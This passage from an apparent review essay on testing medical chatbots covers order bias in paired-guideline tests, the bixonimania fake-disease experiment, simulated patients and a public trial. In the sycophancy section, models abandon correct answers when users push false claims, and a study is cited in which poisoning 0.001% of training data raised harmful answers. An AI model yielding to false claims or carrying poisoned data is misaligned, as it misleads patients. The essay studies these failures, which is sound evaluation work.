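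Omar and colleagues say that they randomised the order of the excerpts for each evaluation. In the supplement, however, nearly every model has the same split, with the altered excerpt first in 252 vignettes and second in 248. Separate draws for 21 models would have produced different splits, so each vignette probably kept the same order for nearly every model. If so, the order can distort the results for a small group of vignettes, even if it balances out over all 500.

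This probably happened with the removed warnings. Eleven of the 21 models chose the altered excerpt in exactly 24 of those 40 vignettes. One of them, GPT-4o-Mini, picked the first excerpt 96% of the time overall. Most likely, the altered excerpt came first in 24 of the 40, and most models detected no important difference and chose the first excerpt. If the order is random, a split at least that uneven occurs about a quarter of the time. The score of 42% is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that models do worst on the most dangerous changes.

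Testers could solve the problem by running each pair twice, once in each order, and giving credit only if the model picks the authentic excerpt both times. A model that always picks the first excerpt would then score zero, and one that guesses at random would score 25%.

### When both excerpts give the same answer

In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model described the two excerpts as identical or equivalent. Omar and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect dangerous changes, which it often was. In one pair, the altered excerpt recommended protamine instead of andexanet alfa to reverse the blood thinner apixaban, and the model called the recommendations identical.

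Other pairs are less convincing. One question is about which scan a stroke patient needs immediately, but the alteration removes advice about blood thinners, so both excerpts give the same answer. The model still had to choose one, though "no relevant difference" would be a reasonable answer. Adding that option would separate models that missed the change from those that treated it as irrelevant.

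Some of the materials also need repair. One "dosing error" leaves every dose unchanged and instead adds an instruction to put standard actions ahead of individual checks. An authentic excerpt includes a warning of a 10% risk of cross-reaction between penicillin and amoxicillin-clavulanate, although amoxicillin is itself a penicillin. The fabricated citations carry an identifier containing the word "fake", which a real forger would avoid. GPT-4.1 quoted the identifier when it rejected one of these citations.

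The experiment measures which document a model prefers, but a wrong preference may not change the treatment it recommends. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test that measured the recommendations themselves, using 12 models and 33 physician-written cases. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The same comparison would work for guidelines. The tester would run each case once with only the authentic excerpt and once with only the altered one, then count how often the recommended treatment changed.

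### Bixonimania

In both of Omar's experiments, the researchers gave the model the false text. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to know whether chatbots would pick up a falsehood from the internet on their own. In early 2024, her team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a website for papers that have not been peer reviewed. The studies described bixonimania, an invented condition of the eyes and surrounding skin, supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing the eyes too much.

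The papers contained plenty of clues that the disease was invented. *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (Stokel-Walker, 2026, in Nature) reports that the results included the words "this entire paper is made up". Osmanovic Thunström told Stokel-Walker that she chose the disease's name because it "sounded ridiculous", and because any doctor would know that mania is a psychiatric term. One author worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, neither of which exists. The papers also referred to Starfleet Academy from Star Trek and Sideshow Bob from The Simpsons, according to *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* (Reuther, 2026).

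ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all repeated the claims as fact, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* says that in 2025, ChatGPT might have suggested bixonimania to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. This is worse than explaining a disease the user has already named, because the chatbot introduces the falsehood.

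*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India made the same mistake. They cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it.

Chatbots might have learned about bixonimania from preprints in their training data, or a live search might have found the preprints or another page that repeated their claims. Reuther writes that chatbots were diagnosing the condition within weeks. This suggests live search, because companies usually take longer than that to train and release a model. Answers from 2025 could have come from either training data or live search.

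The clues also don't show how badly the model itself performed. A model that read the whole paper and still recommended an eye examination for bixonimania would have ignored an explicit statement that the paper was made up. But a search tool may pass on only a title and a few sentences, so the model might never have seen that statement. To find out, a tester would have to ask the same question with search on and off, save every passage the search tool supplied, and then give the model the full paper.

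### The ethics of planting false papers

Researchers and journalists have planted false papers before, usually to test journals. *Trial and Error* describes how the journalist John Bohannon sent a deliberately flawed drug study to 304 journals. Of the 255 that reached a decision in time, 157 accepted it. He withdrew the paper before publication each time, which exposed the editors' failure without giving readers a false finding. *Scientific Hoaxes and the Predatory Paradox* recounts a later hoax about chocolate, in which he let a journal publish the study for a fee of 600 euros.

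The bixonimania papers had to be public, because chatbots can only find public papers. The best defence of the project is that it tested real products in real use, with a mild condition and jokes that any attentive reader would catch. But the jokes protected only people who opened the papers. Someone who asked a chatbot about sore eyes and received only the diagnosis had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and might have put off treatment for a real infection.

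Tangermann notes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that both preprints have since been taken down. Removing them does not remove their claims from models already trained on them or from pages that copied them. Reuther asks whether the researchers should have left the papers online. A prominent retraction notice at the original address would arguably have been better than either removing the papers or leaving them up, since it would warn readers and be visible to search tools while preserving the record.

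Researchers can study some of the same questions without publishing anything. In an experiment described by NYU Langone, researchers replaced as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation, which significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers. This experiment isolates the effect of training, which the preprints could not do.

### What each design can blame

| | Twenty-model study | Paired guidelines | Bixonimania |
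|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the falsehood | The tester, in the prompt | The tester, who also supplies the correct version | The tester until publication, then anyone who copies it |
| Can others repeat it? | Yes, with the same texts | Yes, and in both orders | Only with a new disease and new papers |
| Possible causes of a failure | The model, the framing, or how believable the claim is | The model, the order, or a change that doesn't affect the answer | Training data, search results, missing context, or the model |

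Of the three tests, the Bixonimania test came closest to a real user's experience, but it is the hardest to repeat and its failures are the hardest to explain. News coverage has also made the name unsuitable for reuse, as it did with Casper-Lew Syndrome.

A private search index would keep much of the realism. For the woman with the swollen calf, the tester could write a false claim that a suspected clot can wait for a routine appointment if the patient takes aspirin. The claim would appear word for word in a forum post, a hospital letter and a guideline page. Three matching documents would contain the correct advice that she needs a same-day assessment. In each test, the tester would add one of these six documents to an otherwise identical index, let the system search it, and record which passages reached the model and what it advised.

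If the search never returned the false page, the tester shouldn't credit the model with ignoring it. If the search did return the page and the advice changed from same-day care to a routine appointment, the tester would know which passage caused the change. The correct documents would be the controls. Testing with a private index can't show how a public search engine would rank the false page, so a company would still need to examine its own search results.

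## Simulated patients and conversations of several turns

The tests described so far put all the facts of a case into one message. Real patients leave things out, so a medical AI system has to work out what is missing and ask for it. Testing this requires someone to play the patient and answer the questions. Medical schools have long hired actors to do this, but *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) notes that actors are expensive to recruit and train. Most testers of medical AI have a second language model play the patient instead.

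The tester gives a case record to a language model, which plays the patient and uses the facts in the record to answer questions. A persona sets how the simulated patient behaves, for example anxious, forgetful or distrustful. The system under test sees only the patient's messages. A stopping rule determines when the conversation ends, and a grader scores the transcript.

### One case played by two patients

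Suppose the record describes the woman with the swollen calf, and the tester runs it with two personas that differ only in how clearly they communicate. The clear patient opens with "My left calf has been swollen and sore for two days", and the vague one with "My leg's been bothering me". The system asks both where it hurts, when it started, and whether they have travelled, take any medicines, or have chest pain or trouble breathing.

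| Fact in the record | Clear patient | Vague patient |
|---|---|---|
| Swollen, tender left calf | Obtained | Obtained ("The left one, down the back. Bit puffy") |
| Began two days ago | Obtained | Obtained ("A couple of days, maybe") |
| Long flight last week | Obtained | Missed ("I've been at work all week") |
| Combined contraceptive pill | Obtained | Missed ("Nothing for my leg") |
| No chest pain or breathlessness | Obtained | Obtained ("Don't think so") |

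The system obtains all five facts from the clear patient but only three from the vague one. Without the flight and the pill, a strained muscle looks more likely, and the system might suggest rest and a routine appointment. The reference label is still "see a clinician within 24 hours", so that advice counts as under-triage.

Bad final advice doesn't by itself show whether the system asked too few questions or judged badly from the facts it had. A grader can tell these apart by recording which facts the system asked about, which it obtained, and whether its advice suited the facts it had obtained. The vague patient must mention the pill if the system asks directly about contraception, because otherwise no system could obtain that fact.

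*MEDDIALOGRUBRICS* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores the questions a model asks the patient. It has 5,200 synthetic cases, each with a list of questions that a competent doctor should ask. Language models drafted the lists and clinical experts revised them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the four models tested but covered only about 52% of the expected questions.

Their results also show that the stopping rule can change how models rank. After four turns (a turn is a message and its reply), GPT-5 had covered fewer of the expected questions than DeepSeek-R1, but by the ninth turn it had covered more.

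### MedPI's 366 patients

In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) built a full test of this kind at the company Lumos. They generated 366 synthetic health records with diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results, and turned each into a simulated patient. They stored each patient's history as a set of memories, each with scores for 27 emotions. After every message from the system, another language model updates the patient's emotional state, which affects what the patient recalls and reveals.

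Each patient has a reason for the visit, such as asthma or depression, and an objective, such as advice about medication. There are nine reasons and five objectives, used in 34 combinations. The system starts with only the patient's name and the reason for the visit, and has to ask for everything else. The conversation ends when either side closes it or after 50 messages, a limit that fewer than 1% of conversations reached. The median length was 13 messages, so the system typically sent about seven, including its greeting.

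Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, spoke to each patient up to three times, producing 7,097 conversations. Gemini 2.5 models scored each conversation on up to 105 dimensions, from clarity to drug safety. For each group of dimensions, the grading model first wrote an imaginary committee discussion of the transcript. A separate step then used this discussion to score each dimension from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary).

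GPT-5 averaged between 60% and 70% for core medical competence and for patient safety. These percentages are easy to misread because they come from rescaling the marks:

percentage = 100 × (mark − 1) / 3

A mark of 3, which the researchers treat as competent, converts to 67%. GPT-5's average was therefore close to the competent mark, although 67% would be a poor result in a medical exam.

The scores on separate dimensions are more informative than the averages. OpenAI's models led in every broad area except communication, but they scored 20% or less for pacing the conversation, managing their questions and being concise. The two Claude models scored 15% or less on several parts of differential diagnosis (listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms).

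The finding about differential diagnosis is weaker than it looks. Only 24 of the 366 patients came for a diagnosis. All 24 visits were for anxiety or depression, and the system had this information from the start. If the graders applied these dimensions only to those visits, the finding rests on 24 psychiatric cases. If they applied them more widely, they may have marked systems down for not listing rare diseases when the patient had come for something else, such as lifestyle advice.

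Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their graders agree with medical experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both a grader and one of the nine models tested, and AI graders may favour answers from models in their own family. The researchers released every transcript, so physicians could regrade a sample without running the conversations again.

### Turning errors into single questions

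Running thousands of conversations on every new model is expensive. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces MedMistake, a method that turns errors from MedPI conversations into single questions.

In one conversation, a patient with anxiety mentioned taking ibuprofen. The system suggested an antidepressant such as sertraline and said there were no major interactions, although taking it with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut. The AI graders flagged this error. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a single message from a patient who describes the anxiety and mentions the ibuprofen. A new model passes if its reply doesn't repeat the error.

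The researchers extracted 7,010 errors in this way and tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the resulting questions. If both models avoided the error, Gemini 2.5 Flash could write a harder version of the question for another attempt. At least one of the two models repeated the error in 3,390 cases (48%). The share was 74% for errors in patient safety and triage but only 3% for errors in lifestyle advice.

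Medical experts reviewed 299 of the 3,390 questions and confirmed 211 distinct ones. Twelve models then answered the confirmed questions. GPT-5.2 did best with 53%, followed by GPT-5 with 44%, while Mistral Large came last with 13%.

These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. That selection also puts those two models at a disadvantage against the other ten. The full set of 3,390 questions calls for more caution, because the experts did not confirm about 29% of the questions they reviewed. If the remaining questions are similar, about 900 of them are faulty or duplicates.

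A single question also tests less than the conversation it came from. The message about anxiety already mentions ibuprofen, whereas in a conversation the system might have to ask about other medicines. MedMistake can therefore show whether a model recognises a danger once it has the facts, but not whether it would have asked for them. It works best as a quick first check, followed by full conversations for the models that pass.

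### Whether the simulated patient can be trusted

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,428 cases from real general practice records. GPT-4o-mini played the patients, with personas that varied in personality, language ability, memory and confusion. Each of 16 models had up to ten turns to question the patient, request examinations and tests, and either treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a referral.

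The researchers also ran the same cases and personas with the patient's history supplied at the start, and again with the history available only through questions. Diagnostic accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower on average when the models had to ask. This drop could come from poor questioning or from a simulated patient that gives wrong or incomplete answers.

Two senior physicians checked the simulated patients by reading 32 complete conversations alongside the original records. The sample had two conversations from each model, one with a standard persona and one with a difficult persona.

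| Question for the physicians | Answered yes | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is all the clinical information in this reply consistent with the record? | 96.9% | Whether the patient left out something it should have revealed |
| Could a real patient plausibly have said this? | 93.8% | Whether real patients often talk like this, and whether the whole conversation is believable |
| Does the patient's behaviour reflect the persona? | 87.5% | Whether the difficult personas failed more often |

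The most serious gap is that the audit did not check for omissions. Suppose the system asks the vague patient directly about contraception and she replies, "I'd rather talk about my leg". The physicians would have to mark this reply as consistent with the record, because their instructions allowed "no" only for unsupported or contradictory information. Replies with no clinical content, such as greetings, also counted as consistent. A better audit would include direct questions about every important fact and a count of how many the patient reveals.

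The 87.5% for personas is 28 of 32 conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 95%. If all four failures involved difficult personas, the simulator portrayed those personas properly in only 12 of 16 conversations (75%). Difficult personas are the reason for using a simulator like this, so their results should be reported separately.

The other two figures are supposedly percentages of individual replies. If 3.1% of replies contain a factual error and the errors are independent, about 15% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. However, 96.9% and 93.8% also match 31 and 30 out of 32 after rounding, so they may be percentages of whole conversations. In that case, only about 3% of conversations had a factual error.

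The physicians' published kappa for factual consistency was 0.98. But the 32 conversations had at most ten turns each, so they contained no more than 320 replies. With so few errors, a single disagreement would lower kappa from 1 to about 0.95, which makes 0.98 impossible. Some detail of the published audit must therefore be wrong.

*TherapyGym* (2026) checked its simulated patients by asking an annotator to match each conversation to a patient profile from a choice of ten, and the annotator got all 40 right. This is good evidence that the profiles affected the conversations, although an exaggerated stereotype would be even easier to match. For *DischargeBench* (2026), two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and rated the patients' personality, education, health literacy, recall and medical coherence. Talking to a patient is a more demanding test than reading a transcript,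 because the physician can press for a missing fact.

Testers can also use an AI grader to check far more replies than physicians could read. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tests a decision aid for antidepressants. Its AI grader rated 96.6% of 8,210 medical statements by the simulated patients as accurate. But the study deliberately altered some of the medical facts, and human annotators agreed with each other only weakly (kappa 0.30) on a sample of 292 altered facts. The 96.6% figure is therefore least reliable for statements where the patient was supposed to depart from the record.

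Restricting what a simulated patient can say reduces how often it invents details. Gong and colleagues found that a patient with ordinary instructions invented details at a rate of 12.9%. Splitting the record into separate facts and telling the patient to keep to them lowered the rate to 7.6%. It fell to 4.9% when the program also caught replies that conflicted with the record and made the patient try again. Gong and colleagues call this patient "hallucination-free", although it still invented some details.

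*VeriSim* (2026) lets testers adjust how poorly the simulated patient communicates while keeping the medical facts the same. Human evaluators gave its conversations an average of 4.05 out of 5 for realism. Evaluators can only judge whether a conversation seems realistic, so a trial with members of the public is needed to find out whether real users would behave the same way.

### Clinician agreement in a mental health test

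*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. The researchers published 100 personas, which others can inspect and reuse. Thirty personas are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The last group is a control for chatbots that treat every user as at risk. The researchers randomly assigned the other traits, such as age, isolation and willingness to disclose, and clinicians checked the finished list.

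Early simulated users were unconvincing because they wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks. The researchers then instructed them to match the persona's language and to end the conversation if they no longer expected useful information. Many now leave in apparent frustration.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version with ten personas. Each of three language models played every persona with each of three chatbots, which gave 90 conversations. Three clinicians from a panel of six rated each conversation for safety. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. The AI grader's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

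The same clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well the conversations reflected the intended risk and disclosure. They largely agreed on how safely the chatbot behaved in each conversation, but that doesn't mean a real person at risk would have had such a conversation. The raters worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH. The current version has ten times as many personas and longer conversations, so agreement needs to be measured again, preferably with outside clinicians.

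### Free simulation, scripted replies and real questions

A freely simulated patient can respond to whatever the system asks, but each system has a different conversation. One system may get a lower score because its patient happened to be less forthcoming. Repeating each case several times reduces this problem but adds to the cost.

Belli and colleagues rejected scripts, which give every chatbot identical replies, because a real user's next message depends on what the chatbot has just said. If the chatbot asks the woman with the swollen calf about contraception and the scripted reply is "It's worse when I walk", the conversation stops making sense.

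Testers can also replay questions from real patients. For *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 conversations from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer medical questions. They gave each of five models the patients' messages in the original order, along with the model's own earlier answers. GPT-4o, itself one of the five models, graded 948 answers from 238 conversations against the professionals' replies.

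All five models did worse on follow-up questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

One explanation is that the follow-ups didn't fit the models' answers, because the patients wrote them after reading a professional's answer. A question such as "So should I stop taking it?" is confusing if the model never suggested stopping. Munnangi and Savage tested this by replacing the models' earlier answers with the professionals' answers, so that every follow-up fitted. GPT-5's score on the second follow-up fell further, from 59.0 to 50.0. Claude Haiku was the only model with a statistically significant improvement, and it gained just 3.6 points.

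The researchers conclude that follow-up questions are mostly just harder. That is plausible, but the scoring may also contribute to the lower scores. A fully correct answer had to include any safety warning that the professional gave at that point. Late in a conversation, what a professional adds may depend more on the individual than on the question. Having other physicians answer the same follow-ups would show what score a competent person would get.

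GPT-5 was also wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. Munnangi and Savage call this error propagation. But some conversations are difficult throughout, and wrong answers would cluster in those even if one error didn't lead to another. The poor results with the professionals' answers in place make this explanation more likely.

| Method | Do the patient's messages fit the conversation? | Are they the same for every system? | Can it test whether a system asks good questions? |
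|---|---|---|---|
| Free simulation | Usually | No | Yes, if the patient answers faithfully |
| Scripted replies | Only where the script anticipated the question | Yes | Only for questions in the script |
| Real follow-up questions | Only if the system answers much as the professional did | Yes | No, because the patient can't reply to a new question |

*MedKGEval* (Yu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) combines a script with free simulation. A separate "director" model decides which facts the patient reveals in each round, usually one or two symptoms, and the simulated patient puts them into words. If the system asks about a particular symptom, the director looks it up in a database of medical facts and passes on the details. A grader scores each reply as the conversation proceeds.

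In the swollen calf case, a tester could go further and write one fixed sentence for each fact and persona. A language model would then only have to decide which fact the system had asked about. The patient would sound stiff, but it couldn't invent a symptom, and every system that asked about contraception would get the same answer. A smaller set of unscripted simulations could then show whether the results depend on the fixed wording.

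### Testing a system when the user disagrees

Conversations also let a tester see whether a system keeps a correct answer when the user objects. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It used 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of health questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. A language model wrote a plausible false claim for each question, and a physician checked all the claims.

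The researchers varied four details. The user was a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson. The user either offered no evidence, cited an invented journal article, or cited guidelines from a fictitious organisation. The false claim came either in the opening message or after the model had answered correctly. The system prompt either included the verified answer or did not. Testing all 48 combinations on 500 questions, with five models and ten repetitions, makes 1.2 million trials.

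| Model | Accepted the claim in the opening message | Accepted the claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81% | 0.41% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.15% | 2.69% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4.37% | 8.64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.84% | 9.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 4.50% | 14.12% |
| All five | 2.53% | 6.99% |

Four of the five models gave in more often when the claim came after they had answered correctly than when it came in the opening message. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. When the claim came in the opening message, the grader counted any correct answer as resisting, without checking whether the reply also endorsed the claim. When the claim came after a correct answer, the grader looked directly for a shift towards it. Applying both checks to every reply would make the two columns easier to compare.

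The user's stated role also affected how often the models gave in. When users challenged a correct answer, the models gave in to 5.1% of laypeople, 5.8% of nurses, 8.2% of medical students and 9.0% of physicians. The models had just answered correctly, and in half of the trials they also had access to the verified answer, so they had less reason to defer to a physician than they would when unsure.

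Invented evidence in the opening message raised the rate from 2.0% without evidence to 2.5% with the article and 3.1% with the guidelines. When the evidence came after a correct answer, it lowered the rate from 8.7% to 6.6% with the article and 5.7% with the guidelines. Ping and colleagues suggest that models examine a source more closely when it arrives as a separate challenge. Two models did devote a larger share of their written reasoning to assessing the user's claim in the separate challenge (24.1% compared with 18.2%), though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

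The pattern didn't hold for Qwen2.5, which gave in more often when the challenge cited an article (12.6%) than when it cited nothing (7.9%). The paper calls its two kinds of evidence "single" and "multiple" sources, but an article and a set of guidelines differ in type as well as number. To isolate the effect of the number of sources, a tester could cite one invented article and then three.

The choice of questions affected the results more than the choice of model. Models gave in on 16.6% of trials about risk factors and how common a disease is, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other topics. Two tests with different mixes of questions could therefore produce very different sycophancy rates for the same model.

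GPT-OSS-120B graded all the trials, including its own. Its verdicts agreed well with human labels on a sample of 480 (kappa 0.87). A larger problem is that the user was always wrong, with no control items in which the user was right. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score but would be dangerous when a patient or nurse catches a real mistake.

Consider two invented models, one stubborn and one flexible:

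| | Stubborn model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user is wrong | 2% | 7% |
| Corrects a wrong answer when the user is right | 10% | 85% |
| Correct after the challenge, if users are right 30% of the time | 71.6% | 90.6% |

The last row combines the two kinds of challenge. For the stubborn model, this gives 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.716. A test in which the user is always wrong would rank this model higher, but the model gives more correct final answers only if users are right in fewer than about 6% of challenges.

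Ping and colleagues excluded conversations in which the model's first answer was wrong, so they didn't test whether the model accepts a valid correction. A tester could do this by having the user in those conversations offer the verified answer, with the same roles and kinds of evidence. The excluded questions are probably harder, so a model might resist the correction because it doesn't know the subject. To avoid this, the tester could take a question the model normally gets right, insert a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and have the user correct it.

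Some challenges should change the advice even though the first answer was right. Suppose the system has told the woman with the swollen calf to see a clinician today. If she replies that a physician friend thinks it's a muscle strain that can wait a week, the system should keep its advice. If she replies that she has just become short of breath, it should tell her to call an ambulance.

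## A randomised trial with members of the public

A simulated patient can test whether a system asks good questions, but not what a person would do with its answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical cases and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some had a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models were good at naming the illness when given the whole case, but people who consulted them did worse at this than people without a chatbot.

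### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems people meet in everyday life, including gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario contained more detail than necessary, so readers had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on one of five levels of care for it: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the researchers combined the doctors' lists.

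The researchers recruited participants between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They balanced each group to resemble the UK population. They randomly assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) and 301 to the control group. Each person completed one or two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

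Everyone said which healthcare service they needed and which medical conditions they considered relevant to that decision. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one on the doctors' list. The researchers registered their plan for the human trial in advance but added the tests without people later.

### Naming a condition and choosing where to go

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
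|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the whole case | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3, given the whole case | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+, given the whole case | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | At most about 48% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The 48% follows from the published odds ratio. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The abstract describes chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both questions, but they were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions.

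The gap between the models alone and the people using them was much smaller for choosing the level of care. The models chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases on average, so people who always followed their advice would still have been wrong more than four times in ten. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant. All four groups of people tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. The contrast between 95% and 35% applies only to naming the illness, and a patient's safety depends more on going to the right place for care.

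Part of that contrast may also come from the scoring. Chatbot users named 1.33 conditions on average, and an answer counted as correct if any of them matched. A model may list several conditions, each another chance to match, and the article doesn't report how many the models listed. Scoring only the first condition in every answer would remove this advantage. The scores for level of care don't have this problem, because everyone had to choose a single level.

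Participants' opinions of the chatbots were a poor guide to how much the chatbots helped them. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, despite having named fewer relevant conditions.

### Where the correct answers were lost

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of the conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, an average of about 69%. About 26 percentage points of the fall from 95% to under 35% therefore occurred before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least 34 occurred afterwards. More than half of the fall thus seems to have had a cause other than users giving incomplete or inaccurate information, which is the main explanation offered in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later Google study.

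Users still often left out necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains without saying where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

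The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, includes two messages about the subarachnoid haemorrhage. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The second added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o suggested that the first user rest in a dark room and told the second to go to the emergency room.

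The researchers present this pair as inconsistent answers to very similar messages. But sudden onset is one of the main warning signs of a brain haemorrhage, so the messages differed in clinical content as well as wording. The first answer was still unsafe, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be signs of meningitis. Asking how the headache began would have revealed whether its onset was sudden.

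After a model had named a relevant condition, the user still had to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users could barely tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

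Some conversations made the choice harder. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model began with a correct answer but added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused its reply on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Users also narrowed the replies by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause. But when Llama 3 misread the symptoms in the kidney stone scenario, one user corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Thirty transcripts are enough to identify these kinds of failure, but too few to show how common each one is.

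### Exam scores as a predictor

To see whether an exam could have predicted the trial's results, the researchers took 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the relevant conditions. For each scenario, they compared a model's score on the matching questions with the success of the people using that model. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for identifying conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. In several cases, the model scored over 80% on the exam while its users scored under 20%.

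A model would be expected to score higher on multiple-choice questions than untrained people do on open ones, so the more useful finding is that the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. The exam therefore did not show which scenarios would go badly. Chance may explain some of this, because there were only six questions for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage. Three models are also too few to test whether people get more help from a model with a higher exam score, which a hospital choosing between models would want to know.

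### Simulated users in place of people

The researchers then repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use simple language and keep its messages short. It consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

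A simulation that overstates success could still be useful if the scenarios that were difficult for simulated users were also difficult for people. To test this, the researchers fitted a line for each model relating simulated users' scores to people's scores across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated users was also 10 points easier for people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship.

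| Model consulted | Slope, naming a condition | Slope, level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

The simulated scores didn't predict people's scores for naming a condition. Bean and colleagues call the simulation "only weakly predictive" for the level of care, but a low slope between simulated and human scores doesn't establish that. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, while people's averages were less extreme. If people scored 30% on every scenario where all the simulated users failed, and 60% on every scenario where all the simulated users succeeded, the simulation would separate hard scenarios from easy ones perfectly, yet the slope would be only 0.3.

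If the margins in the table are 95% intervals based on ten scenarios, the correlations for the level of care work out at about 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+. Ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, but simulated users may help to find cases in which people will choose the wrong level of care.

Studies outside medicine have found similar differences between simulated and real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information early and rarely objected to mistakes, which made the customer service system look more successful than it was with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

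In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers made a system look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. A tester therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

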